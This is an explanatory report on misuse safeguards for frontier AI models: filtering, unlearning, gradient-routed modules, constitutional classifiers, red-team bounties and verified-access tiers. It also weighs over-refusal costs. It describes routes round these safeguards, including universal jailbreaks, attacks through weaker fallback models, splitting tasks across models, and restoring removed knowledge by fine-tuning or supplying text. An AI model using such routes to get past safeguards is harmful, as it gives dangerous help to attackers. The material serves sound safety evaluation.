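Anthropic has also studied filtering. Roland and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, published on the company's alignment blog, as showing that filtering is highly effective at removing harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Other leading developers had also mentioned filtering their data by then, but O'Brien and colleagues complained that none gave precise details of what they had removed, how much they had removed or how they had checked the result. Without those details, an outside evaluator could hardly accept a safety argument based on filtering.

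### Supplying the missing text

A filtered model can still use information given in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when the abstract was included. A user could therefore get round the filter by pasting in a paper, or by using a filtered model that can search the web.

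O'Brien and colleagues reply that such a model would offer limited uplift, because a person who can find the paper could read it without the model. That is fair if the user only wants to look up a fact, but it is less convincing for a more capable model, which could explain a paper that a novice would not understand or work out why an experiment had failed. The developers' thresholds for novices concern that kind of help.

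A second protection, "circuit breaking", can cover part of this gap. Like RMU, it trains a model to scramble its own activations on harmful material. Models with both filtering and circuit breaking resisted answering even when the text they were given contained the answer. But no combination of protections survived an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. Using both filtering and circuit breaking is still worthwhile for a company that keeps its weights private, because it can largely prevent fine-tuning, which a company that publishes its weights cannot do.

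O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the models false biology instead of real biology. This gave no clear benefit over filtering alone and often raised the models' scores on the dangerous questions. The researchers suspect that the fake documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

Filtering also requires the developer to decide what is dangerous before training starts. If the developer later discovers a threat that the filter missed, it has to retrain the model or fall back on unlearning.

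### Knowledge in a part that can be switched off

Filtering also gives every customer the same model. A developer that wants one version for accountants and another for virologists has to train each one separately, and every further combination of subjects adds another full training run. Researchers have tried to avoid these extra runs by training a single model that stores its knowledge of each dangerous subject in a separate, removable part.

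In ordinary training, the computer calculates the gradient for each batch of text, which is how every parameter should change to improve the model's predictions. It then changes all the parameters a little, so knowledge of any subject ends up spread throughout the model. Cloud and colleagues proposed gradient routing in 2024, a method that limits which parameters a batch can change, based on the data's label. If text labelled "virology" mostly changes one set of parameters, deleting that set afterwards should remove most of the model's knowledge of virology. Shilov and colleagues developed the idea further in 2025.

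Roland and colleagues, most of them at the company AE Studio, built on both papers in July 2026. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules or GRAM, works as follows:

1. Each layer of the model gets a large core and several small modules, one for each dangerous subject. In the main experiment a module is a tenth of the size of the core.
2. When the model trains on ordinary text, the core learns. In a fifth of these batches a randomly chosen module is also active, so that the core gets used to working with modules on or off.
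3. When it trains on virology, the core and the virology module both run. The module learns from every such batch and the core from a random half of them.
4. After training, the developer switches each module on or off.

The output of a layer is *E*₁(*h*) + *m*₂*E*₂(*h*) + … + *m*ₙ*E*ₙ(*h*), where *h* is the input, *E*₁ is the core, the other *E*s are the modules, and each *m* is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. With four modules, one training run produces sixteen possible versions of the model.

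Training the core on half the virology batches is a compromise. Training it on more of them would give the full model more virology knowledge, but more of that knowledge would also remain after the module was switched off.

Roland and colleagues measured success with a "compute ratio". They trained an ordinary model on all the data and recorded how well it predicted text throughout training. A ratio of 0.6 on a subject means that the model under test predicts that subject as well as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through training. Ideally the ratio would be 1 for subjects that are switched on and 0 for those that are switched off.

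The first test of GRAM used children's stories and a model with 26 million parameters. On story topics that were switched on, its ratio averaged 0.95, against 0.96 for models trained separately on filtered data. For one topic that was switched off, the ratios were 0.61 and 0.65. Much of the skill in predicting a story is knowing English, which every version learns, so these ratios look high for a topic the model is meant not to know.

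The more realistic experiment used 800-million-parameter models, 16 billion tokens of general text and code, and 160 million tokens on four special subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for a company's private code. GRAM roughly matched five separately filtered models with about a fifth of the training compute. When Roland and colleagues then trained models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the gap between models with and without knowledge of a subject widened as the models grew. They suggest that larger models gain more from training on the subject itself, so a model without that training falls further behind.

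GRAM also depends less than filtering on identifying every dangerous document. When Roland and colleagues removed half the labels from the data, the compute ratio on forgotten subjects was 0.85 for filtering and 0.60 for GRAM. A filter lets an unlabelled virology paper through, and the whole model learns from it. In GRAM, the virology module seems to absorb most of the knowledge from such a paper, because that module already specialises in the subject. Roland and colleagues have not confirmed this explanation.

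There is less evidence that the removal lasts than there is for filtering. Roland and colleagues tried to restore the missing subjects by training on about half a million tokens, roughly one six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used. GRAM resisted this much better than an unlearning method did, but its developers expect that a more determined attacker could recover part of the knowledge.

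The largest GRAM model has 5 billion parameters, far fewer than commercial models. OpenAI's GPT-3 already had 175 billion in 2020. Roland and colleagues trained only one model at each of their two largest sizes, and the 5-billion-parameter model gave an odd result on virology that they attribute to poorly chosen settings. They also have not tested how well the separation between core and modules survives the later training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant, which could weaken or strengthen it.

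A further problem is that the cybersecurity module learned from academic papers, while the core learned from large amounts of ordinary code. Switching the module off makes the model worse at predicting security papers. The experiments measured only prediction, not whether the model also gets worse at finding flaws in programs.

### One concept with two uses

Roland and colleagues accept that there may be no method that can separate heavily overlapping capabilities. Kale and Harris measured the problem using pairs of requests, one harmful and one benign, that involve the same concept. They rated how helpful a model was on the benign requests and subtracted how harmful it was on the harmful ones, so a perfect model would score 1.

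On Llama-3.1-8B, RMU did best of the four unlearning methods, with a score of 0.31. Two other copies of the model did better: one trained only on the benign examples scored 0.62, and one trained to refuse the harmful requests scored 0.43. The copy trained only on benign examples started from the same pretrained model, with whatever that model had already learned from the web, so the comparison shows a difference in behaviour rather than the effect of leaving knowledge out.

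Removal may work better on larger models. In the Qwen family, RMU's score rose from 0.26 at 3 billion parameters to 0.53 at 32 billion. But the concepts that RMU and the other methods separated well varied by model. Automation was among the best for most methods on a Qwen model but among the worst for all of them on Llama, so a developer could not assume that a result for one model holds for its successor. The benchmark also leaves out plainly catastrophic subjects such as bioterrorism, which makes it a better guide to fraud and disinformation than to weapons.

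Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, tried to protect the benign uses by constraining how training could change the weights. Ronchetti ran harmless questions from the same field through the model and recorded the activations, which varied mostly along a small number of directions. In the edited layers, 8% of the available directions captured 95% of the variation. If the columns of a matrix *V* are those directions, then *P* = *I* − *VVᵀ* removes them from any activation. Ronchetti multiplied every change to the weights by *P*, so the change had no effect on activations that lay along the protected directions. Training against the harmful text could then alter only how the model handled the other directions.

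The method cut the success rate of harmful requests on Qwen3.5-4B from 22.5% to 3.9%, and the model still answered all the harmless ones. But its score on the WMDP cybersecurity questions only fell from 49.3% to 48.0%. Ronchetti concludes that the method mainly steers the model towards refusing and does not erase the facts. It did not help with a model that almost never refused before. On a fourth model, Granite, the WMDP score fell from 38% to 28%, but general knowledge also fell, from 52% to 32%.

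A method like this may still be a good way to train refusals. It would support a claim of trustworthiness, subject to the usual worry about jailbreaks, but a developer should not present it as evidence of inability. The Granite result shows the opposite risk, that removing the knowledge also removes much of what makes the product useful.

### Where removal is enough

The case for removal is strongest for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The developer of such a model cannot block requests, close accounts or recall copies already released, so an attacker can eventually use whatever the weights contain. Filtering is the best available option because it has withstood the most retraining. A developer could reasonably argue that an attacker would need a large collection of dangerous texts and some skill to reverse it. That argument would hold only up to the amount of retraining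 the developer tested, and it would also have to account for an attacker supplying those texts in a prompt.

Removal also suits products whose customers don't need the subject, such as a model for accountants. If GRAM works at full size, the developer of a general-purpose model could turn off the virology module for most customers and leave it on for a few, though it would have to decide who gets access. Until GRAM is shown to work at that size, the developer would have to pay for a second training run or accept losing biologists as customers.

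Removing dangerous knowledge works much less well for software and mathematics than for biology, because the useful and dangerous abilities in those fields rest on the same knowledge. In biology, much of the danger lies in particular facts and techniques, which a filter can find. But a very capable model might work some of them out from general biology. The experiments so far would not have revealed this, because they only tested models with a few billion parameters on factual questions.

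A developer that relies on removal should test the product as customers will get it. If the product includes web search, testers need to switch it on, because the model may be able to find dangerous papers that it was never trained on.

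## Blocking requests with classifiers

A classifier checks what passes between the model and its users, leaving hazardous knowledge in the model rather than removing it before anyone uses the model. The developer then argues that the public cannot get dangerous help, even though the model could provide it, because the classifier blocks the request or the answer. For this argument to hold, the classifier has to recognise nearly all harmful requests, including those disguised by attackers, and whatever the developer offers in place of a blocked answer must not give the same help. The classifier also has to let most harmless requests through for the product to remain useful.

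### From written rules to a filter

Much of the detailed public evidence comes from Anthropic, where Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, built their filters from a "constitution". This is a list, in plain English, of what the system should allow and what it should block. Their constitution for chemical weapons allows explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications, and blocks help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. The developer turns the rules into a filter as follows:

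1. A version of the model that has no training to refuse writes requests covering every category in the constitution, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them.
2. Software multiplies these examples, for instance by translating and rewording them, and another model adds simulated attacks. The developer mixes in ordinary harmless text so that the classifier also learns what normal use looks like.
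3. The developer trains two language models on the labelled examples. The input classifier scores the user's request, and the output classifier scores the answer while the main model is still writing it.
4. If either score passes a set threshold, the system stops the answer.

If a new danger turns up, the developer can add a rule, generate fresh examples and train again.

The output classifier has the harder job, because it must predict from the first few words whether the whole answer will be harmful. Let *y* be 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, and let *pₜ* be the classifier's estimate that *y* is 1 after it has seen *t* tokens. Training makes this quantity small:

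*L* = *λN* + Σₜ *B*(*y*, *pₜ*), where *B*(*y*, *p*) = −*y* log *p* − (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)

*B* grows as the estimate moves away from the truth. *N* is the usual penalty for predicting the next token badly, which keeps training stable, and *λ* sets its weight. Since the sum covers every position in the answer, a classifier that detects harm early gets a lower total than one that detects it at the end. The system can therefore show the user the answer as it is generated and cut it off partway if the classifier detects harm.

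### The first tests

Sharma and colleagues tested an early version on red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. They invited 405 to a bug bounty, a programme that pays for successful attacks, and estimate that 183 actively took part. Participants could earn up to $15,000 for finding a universal jailbreak, one that works across a whole class of harmful requests. They had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, nobody submitted a jailbreak that got all ten answers with even half the detail an unrestricted model would give. The best submission got five answers at full detail.

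Sharma and colleagues concentrated on universal jailbreaks because a novice carrying out a long scientific procedure needs reliable help at nearly every step. Their most successful participant got full detail on six questions out of ten. If an attacker needed detailed answers at all ten steps and had a 60% chance at each, the chance of getting them all would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. That calculation assumes the steps are independent, but someone who has found a way to get one answer may be able to get the next in the same way. A universal jailbreak mostly removes the protection that comes from having many steps.

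The early version was also unusable as a product, because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version for chemical weapons alone. It increased the share of conversations refused by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. In an automated test, the guarded model refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without classifiers. The bounty participants never attacked this version, so the 3,000 hours and the 0.38-point increase describe different systems.

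A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported that red-teamers attacking the same design at a practical setting found thirteen high-risk vulnerabilities. An attack counted as high-risk if it answered more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unrestricted model would give. Four of the thirteen answered all eight questions, and these four took an average of 27 hours each to find.

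Getting past a classifier can make the model less useful. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions under two attacks, and its score fell from 74% to 32% with one and to 49% with the other. An attacker who gets an answer may therefore get a wrong one. But the gap between the two scores suggests that a better attack would reduce the model's accuracy less.

### A cheaper and stronger design

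Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the request, because some answers look harmless on their own. This worked better but took 50% more computation. They then added a lighter first check that screens everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to the exchange classifier. The first check can tolerate more false alarms, since each one uses only a little extra computation and the user never notices.

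In the final version the first check is a linear probe. As the main model writes, it produces activations, the internal numbers described in the last section. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score. This costs almost nothing, because the model has already computed the activations. During training, the score is an average over sixteen tokens, so that one odd word does not set it off. When the score is high enough, a separate classifier reads the exchange too, and the system combines the two scores:

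*z* = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier)

The combination beats either part alone because the two tend to make different mistakes. About 5.5% of traffic reached the second stage.

| System | Computing cost, older design = 100 | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
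| Two stages, no probe | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is that the new system uses less compute. Cunningham and colleagues also contrast its 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, but in their own comparison the older design's rate had already fallen to 0.073%, so the redesign accounts for little of the drop. The redesign probably improved robustness, but this is not certain. At the older design's rate, red-teamers would be expected to find about four high-risk vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and about one time in nine they would find one or none by chance.

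### The safety margin in numbers

All these systems give a score, and the developer has to decide how high a score must be before the system blocks. Any setting lets some harmful requests through and blocks some harmless ones. Here is an invented example. Suppose a model receives 10 million requests, of which 10 are harmful:

| Setting | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests that pass | Number of harmless requests blocked |
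|---|---|---|---|---|
| High threshold | 90% | 0.5% | 1 | about 50,000 |
| Low threshold | 99% | 5% | 0.1 | about 500,000 |
| Better classifier | 99% | 0.5% | 0.1 | about 50,000 |

A figure of 0.1 means that one harmful request gets through for every ten batches of this size. Even at the high threshold, only about one blocked request in 5,600 is harmful, because harmful requests are rare. Lowering the threshold catches 0.9 more harmful requests and blocks 450,000 more harmless ones, or 500,000 harmless requests for each extra harmful one caught. As with the earlier formula, blocking that many harmless requests is easier to justify for pathogens than for most software.

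The safety margin consists of the extra harmless requests blocked at the low threshold. In its June 2026 account of Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic says it made this margin much larger than in any earlier launch, so a request had to look very clearly safe to get through. The margin also partly protects against jailbreaks, since a weak one may get the user just past the boundary, to an answer that was probably harmless anyway. A narrow jailbreak that reaches one harmful behaviour is worse, and a universal one is worse still, because the margin doesn't help once the whole class of requests is open.

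The example's serious weakness is that it treats the detection rate as fixed. Attackers can see when the system blocks them and try again with different wording. A classifier that catches 99% of the harmful requests in a test set may catch a much smaller share of those a patient attacker sends. Developers therefore measure coverage on ordinary examples and robustness against people trying to get through, and a safety argument needs both measurements.

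### What the user gets instead

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 says that the fallback to a less capable model is automatic in the company's own apps, which tell the user which model answered. Developers who use Fable 5 through its API get a refusal with a stated reason unless they turn the fallback on.

The developer can set a wider safety margin if a weaker model answers the requests that the classifier blocks. An honest user whose request is blocked then loses only the difference in value between the two models' answers. If the weaker answer is worth 80% as much, the user loses a fifth of what they would lose from a refusal, so the developer can tolerate about five times as many false alarms.

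The safety case then needs an argument from inability for the fallback model, showing that it cannot give the dangerous help. In one of Anthropic's tests, models tried to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits. The model underlying Fable 5 succeeded in 88.4% of trials with its safeguards off. Claude Opus 4.8, the fallback at launch, succeeded in 8.8%. Because the classifiers fired consistently across its security tests, Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 gives attackers no more help than Opus 4.8 does.

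This gets harder to maintain as the second-best model improves. Claude Opus 5, released later, wrote working exploits in 52.4% of the same trials, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1. That is probably why Fable 5.1 still sends blocked security requests to the older Opus 4.8. A fallback model may also be easier to attack. The blogger paddo noted that in Anthropic's attack tests of Fable 5.1, every successful attack ran on the fallback model.

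### Fable 5's false alarms

Before Fable 5, Anthropic's classifiers blocked only a narrow set of requests about biological weapons. By the launch in June 2026, Anthropic was no longer sure this was enough. Its models had become better at real scientific work, and it had begun to worry about well-resourced groups doing risky research. It therefore blocked almost all biology requests at first. Anthropic defended this by saying that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. More than 95% of early sessions had no fallback, mostly because few people were asking about biology or security.

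Anthropic updated the biology classifier in August, following the same steps as Sharma and colleagues. It rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, generated new training data and retrained the classifier.

The 85% fall in biology fallbacks could come from a better classifier, a higher threshold, or both. In the invented example, a better classifier reduces false alarms without missing more harmful requests, while a higher threshold reduces them but lets more harmful requests through. Anthropic attributes the change to a classifier that distinguishes harmless from dual-use questions more finely, but its diagram of the update also shows the boundary moving through the former safety margin. Anthropic reports checking that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research. It did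 not publish the share of harmful requests that the classifier missed before or after the update, so outsiders cannot tell whether the risk changed when the product improved.

After the reported bypass that led to Fable 5's suspension in June, Anthropic trained a new cybersecurity classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but acknowledged that it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. MacRumors (2026) reported that users of the coding tool Claude Code could expect around 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity with Fable 5.1 in September. Fable 5.1's classifiers still trigger more often than those on Opus 5, because Anthropic kept a wide safety margin for the more capable model.

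Customers also gained from a rule change that allows Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in source code for anyone, which removes part of the restriction on defenders that Fable 5 had at launch. The newer model is still not allowed to look for flaws in compiled programs, the machine-readable form in which companies usually ship software. Anthropic reasons that defenders normally have the source code of what they are defending, and attackers often don't. A classifier can tell source code from compiled code, which makes the distinction useful, but the rule will sometimes block an honest researcher who is studying someone else's product.

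Anthropic has published more about detection in cybersecurity than in biology. Fable 5.1's classifiers got the highest possible score on a test set of harmful security requests. In an earlier test, Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts by models to exploit flaws in the software that runs web page code in the Chrome browser. The safeguards took an average of 27 turns to flag an attempt, so the model had often done a fair amount of work before the system stopped it. For long tasks, developers need to know both whether and when a classifier fires.

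### A safeguard that users could not see

Fable 5 also launched with a safeguard against using it to build competing AI models. Anthropic worried that the model would speed up other developers who might not have comparable protections. The safeguard targets work such as designing AI chips or building the systems that train large models, and the company expected it not to affect the vast majority of AI research.

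Anthropic at first hid this safeguard from the people it affected. After protests, it changed the safeguard to work like the others. The system card of 11 June, two days after launch, describes a visible fallback to an Opus model.

For most products, a visible safeguard seems clearly better than a hidden one, even though attackers can learn from seeing when it triggers. Had Anthropic hidden its classifier, a researcher whose harmless request triggered it would not have known to complain, try another model or distrust the result. Anthropic would also have lost the complaints that help it find false alarms, which mattered because the company had set the classifier broadly and meant to refine it after launch.

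### What red-teamers found

Anthropic expected Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts, but did not present them as unbreakable. It planned to update them quickly if a universal jailbreak became public.

The largest test before launch was a bug bounty run with Gray Swan, a company that organises attacks on AI systems. By 5 June participants had made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic estimates at around 1,000 hours of work, without finding a universal jailbreak. They found two jailbreaks that each worked on a single task, and both tasks were among the simpler ones. Nearly all this effort went into Opus 4.8, with classifiers very similar to Fable 5's. A private contest on Fable 5 received only 2,000 submissions, none of them successful. Participants could not connect automated attack tools to the model through its programming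 interface or rewind a conversation after a block, though a determined criminal might manage both.

The AI Security Institute got further when it tested the final launch version. Within a few hours, its red-teamers had a jailbreak that produced answers to single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model through several steps of a malicious task in which it used tools, but not reliably through a whole task. The institute was still working on the attack when Fable 5 went on sale. It warned that the time taken did not measure how robust the safeguards were, because it had spent much of that time adapting its methods to long tasks.

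Another outside tester tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on single harmful requests, and Fable 5 complied with none. So the classifiers seem to stop people who copy published techniques, but specialists can develop new ones that work at least on short questions. Similarly, Anthropic's automated attacker, which could rewind after a block, completed 5% of a set of short hacking tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 with its ordinary safeguards.

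The results for Fable 5.1 are similar. The testing company Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on it and never got a working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. Four sessions produced a working exploit, but each time a second, weaker model supplied the critical steps, as in the decomposition experiments described earlier. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have produced comparable results without Fable 5.1. If that is right, the classifiers were effective, because the attacker gained nothing that only Fable 5.1 could provide.

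When testers spend 1,000 hours attacking a classifier and find no universal jailbreak, the developer can reasonably claim that people with similar skills and tools are unlikely to find one in a day or two. The result is much weaker evidence about a group with more time, more automation or more expertise. It also applies only to the classifier that the testers attacked, and Anthropic has retrained Fable's classifiers several times. To turn the result into a risk figure, the developer would have to estimate how many hours real attackers will spend.

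The history of Constitutional Classifiers is a good reason for caution. No one found a universal jailbreak in the first bounty, but red-teamers later found four in a more usable version of the same design. In the bounty for the two-stage system without a probe, no one found a jailbreak that answered every question. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty broke that system, with substantial effort and automated tools. They report no such break for the final version with the probe, which had received 1,736 hours of testing by then.

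Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent all universal jailbreaks. It aims to make finding them take so much time and resources that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale. This claim is easier to defend than invulnerability, but it requires someone to notice and fix jailbreaks, which the classifier cannot do alone. After the June report, Anthropic had a retrained classifier ready within three weeks. A jailbreak that takes experts two weeks to find may be tolerable if Anthropic learns of it the next day, but much less so if they can use it undetected for months.

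## Giving verified users more than the public

Trusted access lets a developer loosen its classifiers for a penetration tester without loosening them for a thief who types the same request. The developer can then argue that the extra abilities go to people who will rarely misuse them. The argument has four premises:

1. The developer can check who a user is and what the work is for.
2. People who pass the check rarely do harm.
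3. Access stays with them and does not reach others through theft, sharing or resale.
4. The good they do with it outweighs the added exposure.

Evžen Wybitul (2025) proposes a general scheme in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, in which each user has verified credentials, such as an affiliation with a research institute. A classifier sorts the model's answers into risk categories, such as advanced virology, and the system releases an answer only if the user's credentials meet that category's requirements. Wybitul suggests building the classifier from small modules inside the model, but leaves open how to verify credentials, where to draw the categories and how well the technical part would work.

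Verifying a user's identity and profession does not show that they have permission for a particular job. A certified penetration tester is allowed to attack a client's network but not the network of the client's competitor, and the request to the model can be identical in both cases. Even a perfect check leaves the developer relying on the user's word about the target.

### Project Glasswing and what it found

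Anthropic had no filter it trusted, so the main protection available was choosing who could use Mythos Preview, and it started with a short list of organisations. *Expanding Project Glasswing* acknowledges that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards robust enough to release a model like this to everyone.

The launch partners in April 2026 included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, and estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could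 affect over 100 million people.

Before the launch, Anthropic had used the model to find thousands of flaws that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to that machine. Another flaw, in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video, was 16 years old. Tolomia (2026) reported in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* that partners had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws by the time of the expansion.

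These totals are impressive, but finding a flaw protects users only after someone fixes it and they install the fix. The totals also don't show how many of these flaws other tools would have found anyway. The FFmpeg case is better evidence on that point, because automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem.

Some of the benefit comes from lifting the safeguards rather than from using the strongest model. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that, on a test of rediscovering known flaws, Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6% and Claude Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off scored 81.3%. If that gap is typical, a developer could give many defenders a less restricted version of its second-best model and still deliver most of the benefit. Anthropic did roughly this until October 2026. Its Cyber Verification Program relaxed the safeguards on Opus and Sonnet models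 for vetted security teams, and it gave Mythos only to the Glasswing partners.

### Anthropic's three tiers

On 6 October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced a new version of the program with three tiers. All three include Mythos, and the Glasswing partners move into the highest. The conditions below come from Anthropic's guide for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program*.

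| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming and ranking flaws | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
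| Users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Evidence | Proof of identity or business registration, description of the work | Proof of a professional testing team | Proof of authority to test such systems, and a list of tasks that Red Team Access blocks |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

For Red Team Access, an established testing firm needs one item from a list that includes a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for reporting a flaw. A smaller firm without any of these can qualify with a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and a redacted document from a recent client job. A company's own red team must show that the company has a serious security programme, for example through a current certificate or a bug bounty that has run for at least a year.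 The team must also confirm that someone with authority over the target approves every test in advance. This requirement addresses the problem of permission, but it still depends on the applicant telling the truth.

The security conditions get stricter with each tier. Defense Access requires multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) and weekly replacement of API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach the model. From 15 December 2026, it will also require phishing-resistant login, and long-lived keys will no longer work. Organisations in the two higher tiers must use company accounts on devices they control, restrict outgoing network traffic and run background checks on staff. Specialized Access adds single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection.

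In every tier, Anthropic forbids mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious purpose. The last rule will catch only attackers careless enough to state their purpose. Approval changes nothing outside cybersecurity, so a tester with Specialized Access still faces the same biology classifiers.

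### OpenAI's permissive models

In April 2026 OpenAI announced that it was expanding its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams defending critical software. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this with the roughly 40 organisations that then had access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Users with the highest level of verification received GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that OpenAI had trained to be more permissive about security work. GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in a limited preview in May.

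The programme now belongs to a product line called Daybreak and has two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware and checking that patches work, and individuals can apply. Daybreak Red covers penetration testing and exploit development, and only organisations can apply. OpenAI ties each tier to particular models:

| Model | Public | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
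| GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

An individual defender gets relaxed safeguards on GPT-6 Sol but not on the flagship GPT-6.2 Astra, which limits the damage if OpenAI's check on individuals fails. Even after approval, the relaxed setting is off by default in OpenAI's Codex app, so ordinary programming stays under the standard safeguards unless the user turns the setting on.

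### Biologists and drug companies

Both companies treat biology more cautiously. When Anthropic offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions in August 2026, biologists and chemists were still limited to its Opus models. The Life Sciences Verification Program is meant to lift that limit by giving members Mythos with safeguards designed for professional research and development. All other safeguards stay in place. Anthropic developed the program with the US government, enrolled a few participants first and now takes applications from life scientists.

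OpenAI built a separate family of models, GPT-Rosalind, for research in biology and drug discovery. Amgen and Moderna were among its first customers. *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) requires applicants to do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and restrict the model to approved users in a secure environment. OpenAI at first accepted only companies in the United States, but opened the programme to eligible organisations worldwide on 11 September.

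GPT-Rosalind has two tiers. Discovery uses an older model for everyday work such as reviewing literature and planning experiments. Research covers frontier biology and includes the newer GPT-6 Rosalind Research. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* mentions that Discovery users face stricter monitoring than Research users. Monitoring the less powerful tier more closely makes sense if OpenAI checks Research applicants more thoroughly before admitting them.

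Evidence of benefit in biology comes mostly from early laboratory work and prediction tests. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Mythos 5.1 designed proteins to bind to 12 biological targets, a first step in developing many drugs. Outside laboratories confirmed that nearly half of the designs worked, compared with a typical rate of 10–15% in the field. In a test with the gene therapy company Dyno Therapeutics, GPT-Rosalind's best of ten attempts at predicting the function of unpublished RNA sequences beat 95% of past human expert scores. Neither result is a treatment yet, and a safety argument that weighs them against the chance of a biological attack compares an uncertain benefit with an uncertain harm.

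### Quick checks and close reviews

An automated check can handle thousands of applicants. For Defense Access, an individual shows a passport or other official photo ID, describes their work, and may have to take a live selfie. This verifies identity fairly well but hardly verifies purpose, since a criminal with a genuine passport and a plausible job description could pass. It also makes bans more effective, because a banned user needs another identity to get verified again, while a public user can often open a new account with a new email address.

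Automated checks can also go wrong for many people at once. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected individual Daybreak Blue users and told them to reapply. It did not disclose how many users were affected or whether any of them should have been refused access in the first place.

In a close review, reviewers can consider why an applicant wants access. For Specialized Access, Anthropic examines each organisation in depth with the US government, and the applicant has to show authority over the kind of system it wants to attack. It is much harder to pose as a power company than as a hobbyist. But the reviewers can handle only a limited number of cases, and Anthropic already warns of delays at the tier below. They also learn little about each employee who will use the model when they review an organisation.

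Using both quick checks and close review is reasonable if the tiers differ enough in what they unlock. The danger would be giving quickly checked users almost everything that closely reviewed users get.

### When a verified tier lowers the risk

Anthropic and OpenAI describe their cybersecurity programmes without saying how often the checks admit the wrong people, so this example also uses invented numbers. Suppose 10,000 people apply to a trusted tier and 10 of them are attackers. Vetting admits 98% of honest applicants and 5% of attackers, and everyone admitted gets the model's full capability. Attackers who fail vetting try to jailbreak the public version instead. They succeed 10% of the time if its filter is lenient and 1% if it is strict.

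| Arrangement | Attackers who get full help, out of 10 | Honest professionals with full access, out of 9,990 |
|---|---|---|
| Full capability for everyone | 10 | 9,990 |
| Lenient filter, no tier | 1 | None |
| Lenient filter and verified tier | 1.45 | About 9,790 |
| Strict filter and verified tier | About 0.6 | About 9,790 |
| Strict filter, no tier | 0.1 | None |

If the developer adds the tier and leaves the public filter unchanged, expected harm rises, here by 45%, because attackers now have a second way in. The tier lowers expected harm only if it lets the developer tighten the public filter. This can happen in practice, because a company whose public model has to serve penetration testers will be reluctant to block exploits. Once the testers have their own tier, the company can block exploits for everyone else.

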